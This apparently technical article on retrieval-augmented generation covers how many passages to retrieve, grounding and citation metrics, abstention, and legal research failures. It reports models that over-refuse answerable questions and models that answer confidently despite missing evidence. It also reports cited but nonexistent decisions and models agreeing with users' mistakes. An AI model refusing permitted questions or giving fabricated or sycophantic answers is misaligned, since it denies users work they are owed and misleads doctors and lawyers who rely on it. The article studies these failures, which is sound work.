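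The amendment would rank sixth of ten for the deposit question, close to the middle. An assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo might well have missed it even with k set to 10.

Later work found a different pattern in longer prompts. *HELMET* (2024), a test suite for long inputs, placed a fact at six evenly spaced depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start, although some, such as Llama 3, still tended to do better when it was at the start.

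The tendency to miss information in the middle of a long text also seems to depend partly on training. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a model, FILM-7B, that was trained on artificial questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with answers that depended on short segments of about 128 tokens. This training greatly reduced the problem. Results from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to where a current model is weak, and a developer has to test the specific model.

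Jin and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no training. They put the best-ranked passage first, the second-best last, and so on inward, so that the weakest were in the middle. This made little difference with few passages but helped consistently with many. If a model reads the start of a long prompt badly, as *HELMET* describes, the best passage may belong at the end.

### Length alone

Some models do worse with a longer prompt even if nothing in it is distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave models short problems in arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They put the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with filler in between. To check that the models could still find the facts and the question, they asked them in a separate run to copy out both word for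 word.

The researchers first used a collection of essays as filler. With 30,000 tokens of it, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B could still copy out 970 of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, about as many as with short prompts, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. When the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces, the losses were mostly smaller. At 30,000 tokens, though, Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7% on every task. Moving the facts to the end, right before the question, didn't prevent the losses either.

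In the strictest version, the researchers masked the filler so that the models could process only the words in the short prompt, but the facts and the question were still numbered as if they were 30,000 tokens apart. Llama's score on MMLU fell from 62.8% to 41.7%, and Mistral's from 53.8% to 42.0%. Du and colleagues connect these drops to earlier findings that training leaves models with a positional bias.

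The larger commercial models' scores changed much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost one percentage point on MMLU and seven on the mathematics problems, while Gemini 2.0 lost about four points on MMLU and gained six on the mathematics problems. That is the length of 60 passages of 500 tokens, so with a large model and a k of 5 or 10, length alone probably matters little. Length matters more to a hospital that runs a small open model on its own computers to keep records private. Llama lost 11 points on MMLU with only 3,750 masked tokens, the length of seven or eight passages.

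Shortening the prompt helped, as it should if length is the cause. Du and colleagues had Mistral first copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from that copy alone. When the original prompt contained 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised the model's score on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method depends on the model copying the right text, which is much easier with a mathematics problem among essays than with a stack of similar contracts.

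### What happens as k rises

When a developer raises k in a real system, these effects occur together with the gain in recall. Jin and colleagues measured the combined effect on Natural Questions with four models and two retrievers. At k = 40, the stronger retriever, e5, which searches by meaning, had a recall of 0.90, against 0.73 for keyword search. As k increased, accuracy with e5 first rose and then fell sharply or leveled off, while accuracy with keyword search mostly kept rising or fell only slightly. A better retriever finds the evidence at a smaller k, and the passages it adds after that are mostly convincing distractors.

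Even when extra passages don't reduce accuracy, they can add very little to it. Liu and colleagues found that going from 20 retrieved passages to 50 improved accuracy by about 1.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% for Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

Models also differ a great deal in how many passages they can use. In *RAGGED*, Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) tested models with 1 to 50 passages on Natural Questions, on HotpotQA, whose questions need at least two passages, and on BioASQ, which has biomedical questions. GPT-3.5 and two of Google's FLAN models mostly did best with ten or more passages and showed no clear decline after that. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku did best with fewer than five, then got steadily worse as more were added. On Natural Questions items where the search had found a right passage, the Llama 3 models did worse with ten passages than with none.

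Claude Haiku had the largest window, at 200,000 tokens, but made the poorest use of additional passages, so window size was a poor guide to the best k. The FLAN models' results may have stayed steady partly because their windows held only 2,000 tokens, so passages far down the list may never have reached the models.

*On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Vladika and Matthes, 2025) tested models from June 2024 on questions that need an explanation of a sentence or more. The biomedical questions came from BioASQ, with about 10 million PubMed abstracts as the corpus, and the encyclopedic ones came from QuoteSum, with Wikipedia as the corpus. The scores below are all from tests with keyword search. They show the average probability, in percent, that the model's answer implies the human-written one, as estimated by another model, rather than the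 share of answers that were correct.

| Snippets | GPT-4o, biomedical | Mixtral, biomedical | GPT-4o, encyclopedic | Mixtral, encyclopedic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 23.9 | 29.4 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| 1 | 18.9 | 23.5 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 24.1 | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 20.9 | 26.1 | 14.4 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| 15 | 26.5 | 31.1 | not tested | not tested |
| 20 | 27.9 | 32.0 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
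| 30 | 27.4 | 31.6 | 16.2 | 18.8 |

On the biomedical questions, answers were worse with one to ten snippets than with none, and retrieval began to help only at 15. On the encyclopedic questions, GPT-4o's score fell with snippets and never returned to its level without them, while Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, improved from the first snippet. The instructions partly explain these results. The researchers asked the models to use their best knowledge when there were no snippets, and to base their answers on the context when there were. A model that follows the second instruction may leave out things it knows, even if the search has found nothing useful.

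Scores dropped slightly from 20 to 30 snippets in all four columns, but by at most half a point, so it is safer to say that they leveled off. When Vladika and Matthes supplied only snippets that experts had selected for the biomedical questions, scores did not decline, and Mixtral's rose from 36.5 with one snippet to 50.7 with up to ten. This fits the view that additional passages do harm mainly when they are irrelevant.

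In systems that search in several rounds, k is the number of passages per search, so the total grows with each round. Three searches with three passages each would give the model nine. *Erase to Improve* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2025) tested one, three and five passages per search with two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on four sets of questions that require several steps. Measured by exact match with the reference answer, three passages did best in four of the eight comparisons and five did best in the other four. One passage did worst in seven. The researchers call three the most robust choice, but the evidence for three over five is thin.

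In the most recent of these tests, Li and Chen varied k in their own trust-scoring system, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and 300 questions from MS MARCO, a set of real web searches. The share of correct answers was 41% with one document, 43% with three, 46% with five, 45% with ten and 42% with twenty. Over the same range, the share of factual documents fell from 95% to 73%. The drop from 46% to 42% is a difference of about 12 answers, so it is weak evidence of a decline. Ordinary retrieval might well have produced a steeper decline on this corpus because, unlike their system, it doesn't rank trustworthy documents higher or warn the model about the others.

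Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and these studies don't show whether accuracy still falls at large k with leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Two findings suggest a smaller decline. Large models had steadier results in the length experiments, and Hamilton and colleagues found that two small OpenAI models from 2026 did better with three complete manuals than with retrieved passages. But GPT-5 had trouble with planted documents, which suggests that convincing distractors could remain a problem after the effects of length and position have faded.

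### Why no single k fits

A k that suits one corpus can be wrong for another, even with the same model and questions. Vladika and Matthes also ran the biomedical questions on a corpus of only about 8,000 abstracts, each relevant to at least one question. GPT-4o scored 23.9 without sources. With ten snippets (k = 10) and search by meaning, its score rose to 31.0 on the small corpus but fell to 19.9 on the large one. A developer who tests an assistant on a few hundred sample documents and then connects it to the firm's whole archive could see the same reversal.

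The wording of a question also changes the results. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, superfluous detail, vagueness or a formal tone to questions and measured recall at different values of k. Keyword search handled typing errors better than search by meaning did, but handled superfluous detail worse. On biomedical questions, superfluous detail hurt keyword search more than typing errors in a quarter of the words did. If a developer chooses k using tidy test questions, it may therefore be too small for a doctor who types in a hurry or a lawyer who pastes in the client's whole story.

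Values of k from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the passages differ in length. Liu and colleagues used passages of up to 100 tokens, so 20 of them come to at most 2,000 tokens, the same as four of the 500-token passages in the earlier examples. Vladika and Matthes used single sentences as snippets, so their finding that answers improved up to about 20 snippets doesn't justify sending a model 20 long passages.

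A developer can still find a reasonable setting by measuring R(k) and u(k) separately on questions from the system's real users. Measuring R(k) only requires someone to mark the passages each question needs and check whether the search finds all of them. The developer can then measure u(k) by running the model on the questions where the search found them all. If R(k) is 0.60 and u(k) is 0.95, most errors come from missing evidence, and a larger k or a better search should help. If R(k) is 0.95 and u(k) is 0.70, the search already finds the needed passages for nearly all questions, and fewer or cleaner passages are more likely to help. Simple and multi-passage questions need separate measurements, since a single average can hide that one group needs a much larger k than the other.

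## Does a model notice when its passages are not enough?

However many passages a search returns, it will sometimes miss one that the answer needs. The model's safest response is then to say that the sources don't settle the question, or to search again. But it can do this only if the question or the passages reveal the gap, and often they don't.

### Grounded but wrong

The table gives an invented example of each combination of correctness and grounding.

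| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The model receives both the six-year statute and the amendment, and answers "four years". | The model receives only the start of the antibiotic passage. For a patient with severe kidney disease, it answers "500 mg every eight hours". |
| **Ungrounded** | The model receives excerpts about HIV drugs. Asked which cells the virus infects, it answers "mainly CD4 T cells" from its training. | The model receives passages about deposits, answers that the client has ten years to sue, and cites a decision that doesn't exist. |

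A lawyer who looks up the nonexistent decision will discover the error. Checking the citation for the wrong dose won't reveal the mistake, because the cited passage does give 500 mg every eight hours. Most readers would draw the same conclusion as the model from that text. A model more faithful to its sources would make the same mistake, and the accurate citation makes the wrong answer more convincing.

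### Measuring grounding

To measure grounding, evaluators often split an answer into claims, each short enough to be true or false on its own. A person or another model then judges whether the passages support each claim, and the score is the share of supported claims. Evaluators need to split answers carefully, because cutting "The landlord has 30 days unless the tenant abandoned the flat" at "unless" would turn a correct claim into an incorrect one.

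Answers with citations allow two further measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their own citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that a statement actually needs. Suppose a model answers the doctor's question about the antibiotic in four statements, citing passages A, B and C:

| Statement | Citations | Supported? | Citations needed |
|---|---|---|---:|
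| The dose is 500 mg every eight hours. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The patient can take it with meals. | A, B | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The patient should take a missed dose as soon as possible. | A, C | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Treatment usually lasts seven days. | None | No | – |

Citation recall is 3/4 and citation precision is 3/5. If the model dropped the fourth statement and the two unneeded citations, both scores would rise to 1, but the dose would still be six times too high. These measures compare an answer only with the passages in the prompt, so a source that the search never retrieved can't affect them. Finding an error caused by a missing source requires comparing the answer with an expert's or searching the corpus again.

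Citation quality also changes with k. Leto, Bhati and colleagues measured this in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) for two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The table shows Mistral's results on ASQA, a set of 948 ambiguous questions with answers in Wikipedia. All figures are percentages. Correctness is the share of reference answers that appeared word for word in the model's response.

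| k | Relevant passages found | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.3 | 30.7 | 52.3 | 63.7 |
| 5 | 28.4 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 59.0 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 58.5 | 53.9 |
| 20 | 49.0 | 38.1 | 53.8 | 47.4 |
| 100 | 69.2 | 32.8 | 25.9 | 24.0 |

Increasing the number of passages from 5 to 100 more than doubled the share of relevant passages in the prompt, but citation recall fell by more than half. Even when citation recall was highest, more than a third of the statements lacked full support from their citations.

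The researchers also kept the prompt at ten passages and replaced some of the relevant ones with similar but irrelevant text. On Natural Questions, citation recall fell from 75.0% with all the relevant passages to 60.8% with half of them. The effect was less clear on ASQA, where several passages often support the same answer. Most statements were still fully supported by the sources they cited when half the relevant passages were missing, so a fairly good citation score is a poor guide to whether the evidence was complete.

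### Sufficient context

Another approach is to judge the passages before looking at any answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that context. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

Sufficiency is stricter than relevance. A later post by two of the researchers, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), illustrates the difference with a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant, but it isn't sufficient because it doesn't name the laboratory.

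Such passages can also make answers worse. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example of a question about who won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball. Without retrieval, the small model Llama 3 8B correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. It no longer did so when given a passage that described his record six awards but left out his name.

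The definition doesn't require the plausible answer to be true. Joren and colleagues deliberately left that requirement out because a system in use has no answer key. A check for sufficiency can therefore catch only some of the gaps in the earlier examples. The words "Subject to section 12" in the invented tenancy statute would alert a careful rater, but the old statute that allows six years to sue contains no such hint, so on its own it counts as sufficient context for the wrong answer.

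*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on a similar problem. The researchers replaced the correct answer in one of five passages with a plausible wrong one, and the other four contained no answer. Instructing the models to abstain didn't solve the problem, which isn't surprising, since the altered passage looks just like a good source.

### How often models answered anyway

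Joren and colleagues tested whether a model could tell if a context had enough information to answer a question. They had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts without consulting the reference answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. It first listed the smaller questions that an answer would depend on, then checked each against the context. Searching the context for the reference answer matched 81% of the labels, but a live system has no reference answer to search for.

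People had labeled 63 of the contexts sufficient and 52 insufficient. The researchers then gave the same questions and contexts to five models from 2024 and sorted the responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations, which they defined as any incorrect answer.

| Model | Correct, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Wrong, sufficient context |
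|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

All five models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient context, but answered 15% to 40% of these questions incorrectly. GPT-4o gave 8 wrong answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 21. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very reliable with sufficient context but wrong more than a third of the time without it. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only 52 questions.

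The researchers next used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label larger samples from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts. In MuSiQue, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, even though the test set supplies its own passages. Cutting contexts off at 2,000 tokens instead of 6,000 made somewhat more of them insufficient, while raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference.

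The leading models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context on these larger sets, according to the paper. Some of the questions had only two possible answers. In other cases, the passages contained part of the evidence and the model supplied the rest from its training. A system that refused every question with insufficient context would therefore lose many correct answers, though a lawyer couldn't verify them from the passages.

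Joren and colleagues also report that models abstain less when they receive passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every FreshQA question without passages and on 18.6% with them. This drop isn't necessarily a fault, because the passages were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions, so a model that relied only on them should have abstained on about 23%.

Rashtchian and Juan report in their post that Gemma's share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Comparing these figures requires care because the first covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the passages were insufficient, and these may well have been harder.

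### Answering selectively

A system can also weigh several signals to decide whether to answer. Joren and colleagues combined the answering model's estimate of its own chance of being right with a cheaper model's label for whether the passages were sufficient. They used a simple statistical formula to predict the risk of error from these two signals, and the system declined to answer when that risk was too high.

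Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it instead declines 30 of them, 24 of which it would have gotten wrong, it gets 54 of the remaining 70 right. Its accuracy on answered questions rises from 60% to 77%, but its coverage (the share of questions it answers) falls from 100% to 70%, and it loses six correct answers.

In the study, adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence raised accuracy on answered questions by up to 2% to 10% over confidence alone at the same coverage. The largest gain was for Gemma on HotpotQA. Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue, probably because it got most of those questions wrong.

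The cheaper model had a small window, so it judged the context in 1,600-token pieces and called the whole context sufficient if any one piece was. This is a poor test for statutes, because a piece could pass if it contained a rule but not its exception, and evidence split across two pieces could fail even though the answering model had all of it.

Training a model to abstain worked less well. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue examples and changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 questions that had insufficient context. Training lowered the model's abstention rate on the test questions from 11.8% to 2.2% and raised its rate of wrong answers from 59.4% to 74.8%. When trained without the "I don't know" examples, the model never abstained, so those examples had some effect, but not enough to offset the rest of the training, which taught the model to answer.

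### When guideline excerpts lack the answer

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval from American, European and World Health Organization guidelines. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and the medical model MedGemma 27B, answered 63 open questions, ranging from basic facts to long case descriptions. The prompt told the models to point out when the excerpts were insufficient and then answer from their best medical judgment. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 5 against expert-approved answers.

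Retrieval slightly lowered both models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and medical knowledge, and didn't change their scores for potential harm. In many cases, the models wrote that the excerpts lacked the answer. They sometimes declined to answer at that point instead of using general knowledge, as instructed. In one response, a model wrote that the excerpts didn't cover the main types of cell that HIV infects, which is basic knowledge that a clinical guideline has little reason to include.

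The researchers then removed the questions for which a model's output stated that the information was missing. On the remaining questions, retrieval improved Llama's scores in the two harder categories (exam-style questions about patients, and complex cases) but still lowered them on basic facts. It improved MedGemma's scores only on the exam-style questions.

Removing those questions changes what the comparison measures. Suppose retrieval raises the average score from 3.5 to 4.0 on 15 questions for which it finds the right excerpt, and lowers it from 4.0 to 2.0 on five for which it doesn't. Over all 20 questions, the average falls from 3.63 to 3.50, although retrieval helps with three quarters of them. The comparison over all 20 measures the system a doctor would use, since a doctor can't leave out the questions for which the search will fail. The comparison over only the 15 comes closer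 to measuring how well a model uses good evidence, which is u(k) in the earlier formula.

The second comparison isn't a clean measure of u(k) either, because it excludes questions based on the models' own statements. It keeps questions where a model missed a gap and drops those where a model wrongly reported one. The remaining questions may also differ between the two models. There were only ten exam-style questions originally, so removing a few could noticeably change the average.

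The scoring model also often flagged responses for keeping so close to the excerpts that they failed to address the question. These responses could be useless to the doctor even when they were fully grounded in the excerpts.

### Abstention tests from 2026

Testing abstention requires questions that a system shouldn't be able to answer, and it is easy to write bad ones. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, examined SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. When they paired passages with unrelated questions, counting shared words ranked the answerable question above the unanswerable one 99.3% of the time. When people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage, the figure fell to 57.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A model can therefore do very well on a test that uses unrelated questions just by noticing the change of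 topic.

In a more careful test, 12 small open models were told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. When the evidence was insufficient, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions, depending on the model. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the lowest rate, but it also refused 18.3% of the questions with sufficient evidence.

The broadest recent test resembles the case of a law that changed after the corpus was last updated. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about the video game Minecraft, using a March 2025 copy of its online encyclopedia. That copy contained the answers to 700 questions, while another 300 concerned features that the encyclopedia documented only later. On those 300, a model got credit for saying it lacked the information, but not for saying the feature didn't exist. The reverse applies to a legal question with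 a false premise, where the model should object to the premise.

Correct abstention averaged 17.1% without retrieval and 56.4% with five passages across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Retrieval therefore helped models recognize these gaps. The earlier study could not show this because its overall abstention rates mixed answerable and unanswerable questions.

Retrieving more text reduced the benefit. For the 11 models tested with both settings, going from five passages to ten lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. In another comparison, adding a reranker and rewritten queries lowered it for all 12 models, from 54.7% to 49.8% on average. This fits the earlier finding that distractors from better retrievers do more harm.

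Iterative retrieval, in which the model could request up to two more searches, reduced correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4% across the 40 combinations. The average score on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched further and answered it using a passage about Magma Cubes. A legal assistant could similarly answer a question about one statute using a neighboring one. The experiment doesn't establish whether the extra text or the repeated self-assessment caused the drop in correct abstention.

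Google promotes a similar method as a way to avoid guessing. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a component that identifies what is missing and requests another search. In its example, the first search of a hospital record finds a patient's medications and diet but nothing about allergic reactions, so the system searches again for "rashes". The system correctly answered 90.1% of the questions in a multi-step test, even with three irrelevant collections added. But those questions had known answers, so the result is no evidence that the system stops when a record doesn't mention an allergy.

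Among the models DeclineCraft tested, GPT-5 mini correctly abstained on 70.3% of the unanswerable questions when given five passages, and Gemini 3 Flash on 71.3%. The test didn't include the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. But larger and newer models weren't significantly better at abstaining in this test, although larger models did answer more accurately. A firm therefore can't assume that upgrading its model will fix the problem.

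### The cost of abstaining too often

A system can avoid wrong answers by declining every question, and in DeclineCraft, training models to abstain moved them partway toward doing so. Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Strict instructions can have the same effect. When Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt from *RefusalBench* (2025), an earlier abstention test, that told models to answer only from the passages, the models declined many questions they could have answered.

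Declining more questions can still prevent more wrong answers than correct ones. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) varied how readily a system built on Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer. At one setting, it answered 84.0% of questions, and 27.1% of those answers were wrong. At a stricter setting, it answered 74.3%, and 21.0% of those answers were wrong. Per 1,000 questions, the stricter setting would avoid about 72 wrong answers and lose about 25 correct ones.

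However, a product that declines more often than another doesn't necessarily make fewer errors. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), OpenAI's system declined 3.3% of questions and answered 98.0% of the rest correctly. Google's declined 0.2% and got 97.0% of the rest right, while CustomGPT.ai's declined 11.1% and got 97.5% right. Per 1,000 questions asked, that is roughly 19 wrong answers for OpenAI, 30 for Google and 22 for CustomGPT.ai. CustomGPT.ai's system declined more than three times as often as OpenAI's and still gave slightly more wrong answers.

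How often a system should decline depends on what an error costs. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, a wrong answer costs L, and declining costs c because someone has to look the matter up, then answering is worthwhile when:

p > 1 − c ÷ L

If a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as making a doctor search the guideline, the system should answer only when p is above 0.95. For a preliminary legal search that a lawyer will check anyway, a wrong answer might be only twice as bad as a refusal, and the threshold would be 0.50. The rule works only if the system's estimate of p is realistic. If the passages include the six-year statute but give no sign of the amendment, the estimate could be very high and the answer still wrong.

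## What goes wrong in legal research?

A passage can answer a lawyer's question clearly and still have no authority over the client's case. Its authority depends on where and when the events took place, which court wrote it, and what later courts and legislatures did. The passage often includes none of this information, so neither the search nor the model can detect the problem from the text alone.

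### Why similarity doesn't measure authority

Suppose the client with the unreturned deposit rented a flat in Ohio. The closest match in the corpus may be a Texas decision on an almost identical dispute, but an Ohio court doesn't have to follow it. A trial court's opinion may match the question better than a supreme court's ruling, even though the supreme court's ruling prevails if they conflict. If the dispute arose in 2019, the lawyer will usually need the law as it stood then. When a later decision overrules an earlier one, the text of the earlier one doesn't change, so it matches questions as well as before. As with the abandoned tenancy, the exception that decides the case may not mention deposits.

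*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) uses examples from the Brazilian constitution to describe structural, temporal and causal limits of retrieval by similarity. The structural limit is that a search can return a list item without the opening lines it depends on. For example, a search about church taxes may return the item "religious entities and temples of any cult" from Article 150, but not the ban on taxing them. The similarity between two passages is the same in both directions, so it can't show that the item depends on the opening lines but not the reverse.

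Article 6, which lists social rights, illustrates the temporal limit. An amendment added housing to the list in 2000, so someone who asks whether the right to housing existed in 1999 needs the older version. But successive versions share most of their words, so their vectors are very similar. The corpus may not contain the older version in full, because amendments typically state only the new wording.

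Courts can also change the law while the text stays the same. The clause on the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution has kept its wording since 1988. In 1991, the Supreme Court held that the clause allowed imprisonment after a conviction on appeal, before the judgment was final. It reversed this position in 2009, returned to it in 2016 and reversed it again in 2019. A search could return the right clause and still leave the lawyer mistaken about the current law. De Martim's causal limit is that a similarity score can't identify the official acts, such as these four rulings, that give a text its current force.

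De Martim makes a good theoretical case that similarity alone can't guarantee a valid source, but doesn't compare any systems. A product may also filter by date and court or check for later decisions, so we can't tell from this argument how often lawyers receive outdated law.

### A precedent without the decision that overruled it

In an invented case, a landlord kept a tenant's deposit of $1,500 and never sent a list of the damage. The tenant's lawyer asks, "Can a tenant recover double the deposit if the landlord sent no itemized list?" In 2009, the state's supreme court had answered yes in *Hale v. Morris*, whatever the landlord's reasons. In 2021, the same court overruled *Hale* in *Ortiz v. Lane* and limited the penalty to landlords who act in bad faith. The search produces this ranking, and k is 5:

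| Rank | Passage | Can the lawyer rely on it? |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | *Hale v. Morris*, 2009: without an itemized list, the landlord owes double the deposit | No |
| 2 | Appeal court, 2014: applies *Hale* to a list that arrived late | No |
| 3 | Trial court, 2017: awards double the deposit under *Hale* | No |
| 4 | Statute: the landlord must send an itemized list within 30 days | Yes |
| 5 | Another state's supreme court, 2022: double the deposit for a missing list | Not binding here |
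| … | | |
| 23 | *Ortiz v. Lane*, 2021: "We overrule *Hale* and require proof of bad faith" | Yes |

The model answers that the landlord owes $3,000, citing *Hale* and the two decisions that followed it. But the client can recover this amount only by proving bad faith, and the lawyer has no reason to look for such proof. As with the old six-year statute, the answer is grounded and the passages look sufficient, and here four courts also seem to agree.

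*Ortiz* ranks low because the sentence that overrules *Hale* mentions neither deposits nor lists. Much of the rest of the opinion discusses when a court should depart from its own precedents. The passages in *Ortiz* that best match the question may be those that summarize the old rule before rejecting it. If the search returned one of them, the model could cite the 2021 decision for the rule it abolished.

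There is also more text about the older law. Suppose 40 decisions applied *Hale* in the 12 years before *Ortiz*, and five have applied *Ortiz* since. Decisions restating the old rule would then outnumber those restating the new one by eight to one. Raising k to 25 would retrieve the overruling passage, but perhaps also 20 that contradict it. The model would have to work out from the dates and courts, if the passages still include them, that the one passage outweighs the 20.

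Legal publishers maintain databases called citators, which record how later decisions have treated each case. Looking up *Hale* in a citator would reveal the problem immediately, because citators use recorded links between cases rather than similar wording.

### What commercial tools got wrong

The first systematic test of commercial legal research tools found several errors of this kind. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three products that combine a language model with a legal database: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They registered their questions in advance, ran them between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

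Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, compared with about 41% for Westlaw's tool. Ask Practical Law AI answered only 19% accurately, mainly because 62% of its answers were incomplete. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without any documents. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools gave a direct answer, it wasn't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, so there were more opportunities for mistakes.

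In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on car searches from *Arturo D.* as current law, citing *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overruled *Arturo D.* In another, it applied the "undue burden" test to abortion laws, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned that test in 2022. It cited a decision that described the older case law but had not itself been overturned, so checking only that decision in a citator would not have revealed the error.

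Ask Practical Law AI also relied on the abandoned test, although it cited three articles that discussed the reversal, one of them in its title. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not which parts had reached the model. The passages on the reversal may have been missing from the model's input, or the model may have failed to use them.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software wrote the statement first, then withheld citations to cases that the company's citator had flagged. If so, the safeguard removed the citation that a lawyer would need to catch the error.

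Magesh and colleagues estimated, with the same uncertainty, what contributed to the hallucinated answers. An answer could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
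| Model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's search results often looked relevant, but the model misread them. In one case, a company had announced that it would recognize the intellectual property of players in its virtual world. The tool reported this as the court's own position, an error that a better search wouldn't have prevented.

### Newer tests and court cases

These figures describe products from early 2024. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared a group of lawyers with ChatGPT and three newer legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law. All four scored higher than the lawyers, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, but struggled with questions that involved several jurisdictions. Their scores were within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark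 Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), so the specialized products had little or no advantage over ChatGPT.

The published results don't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so they can't show whether the tools from the 2024 test have improved. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public. If vendors publish only the results they like, the public scores will make the market as a whole look better than it is.

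The best-known court cases involve invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for citing decisions that a chatbot had made up. De Martim lists similar cases from the United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil but doesn't link any of them to a retrieval-based tool.

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California insurance case, does involve such tools. A lawyer used Google Gemini and two Thomson Reuters products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, to prepare the outline of a brief. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the decisions didn't exist. A court-appointed official ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000, but he didn't establish in the order which tool had caused the errors.

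Court records probably contain few cases like *Hale* because citations to overruled decisions are harder to spot than invented ones. Anyone who looks up an invented decision will find nothing, but recognizing an overruled one requires knowing the later law.

### Does retrieval set the ceiling?

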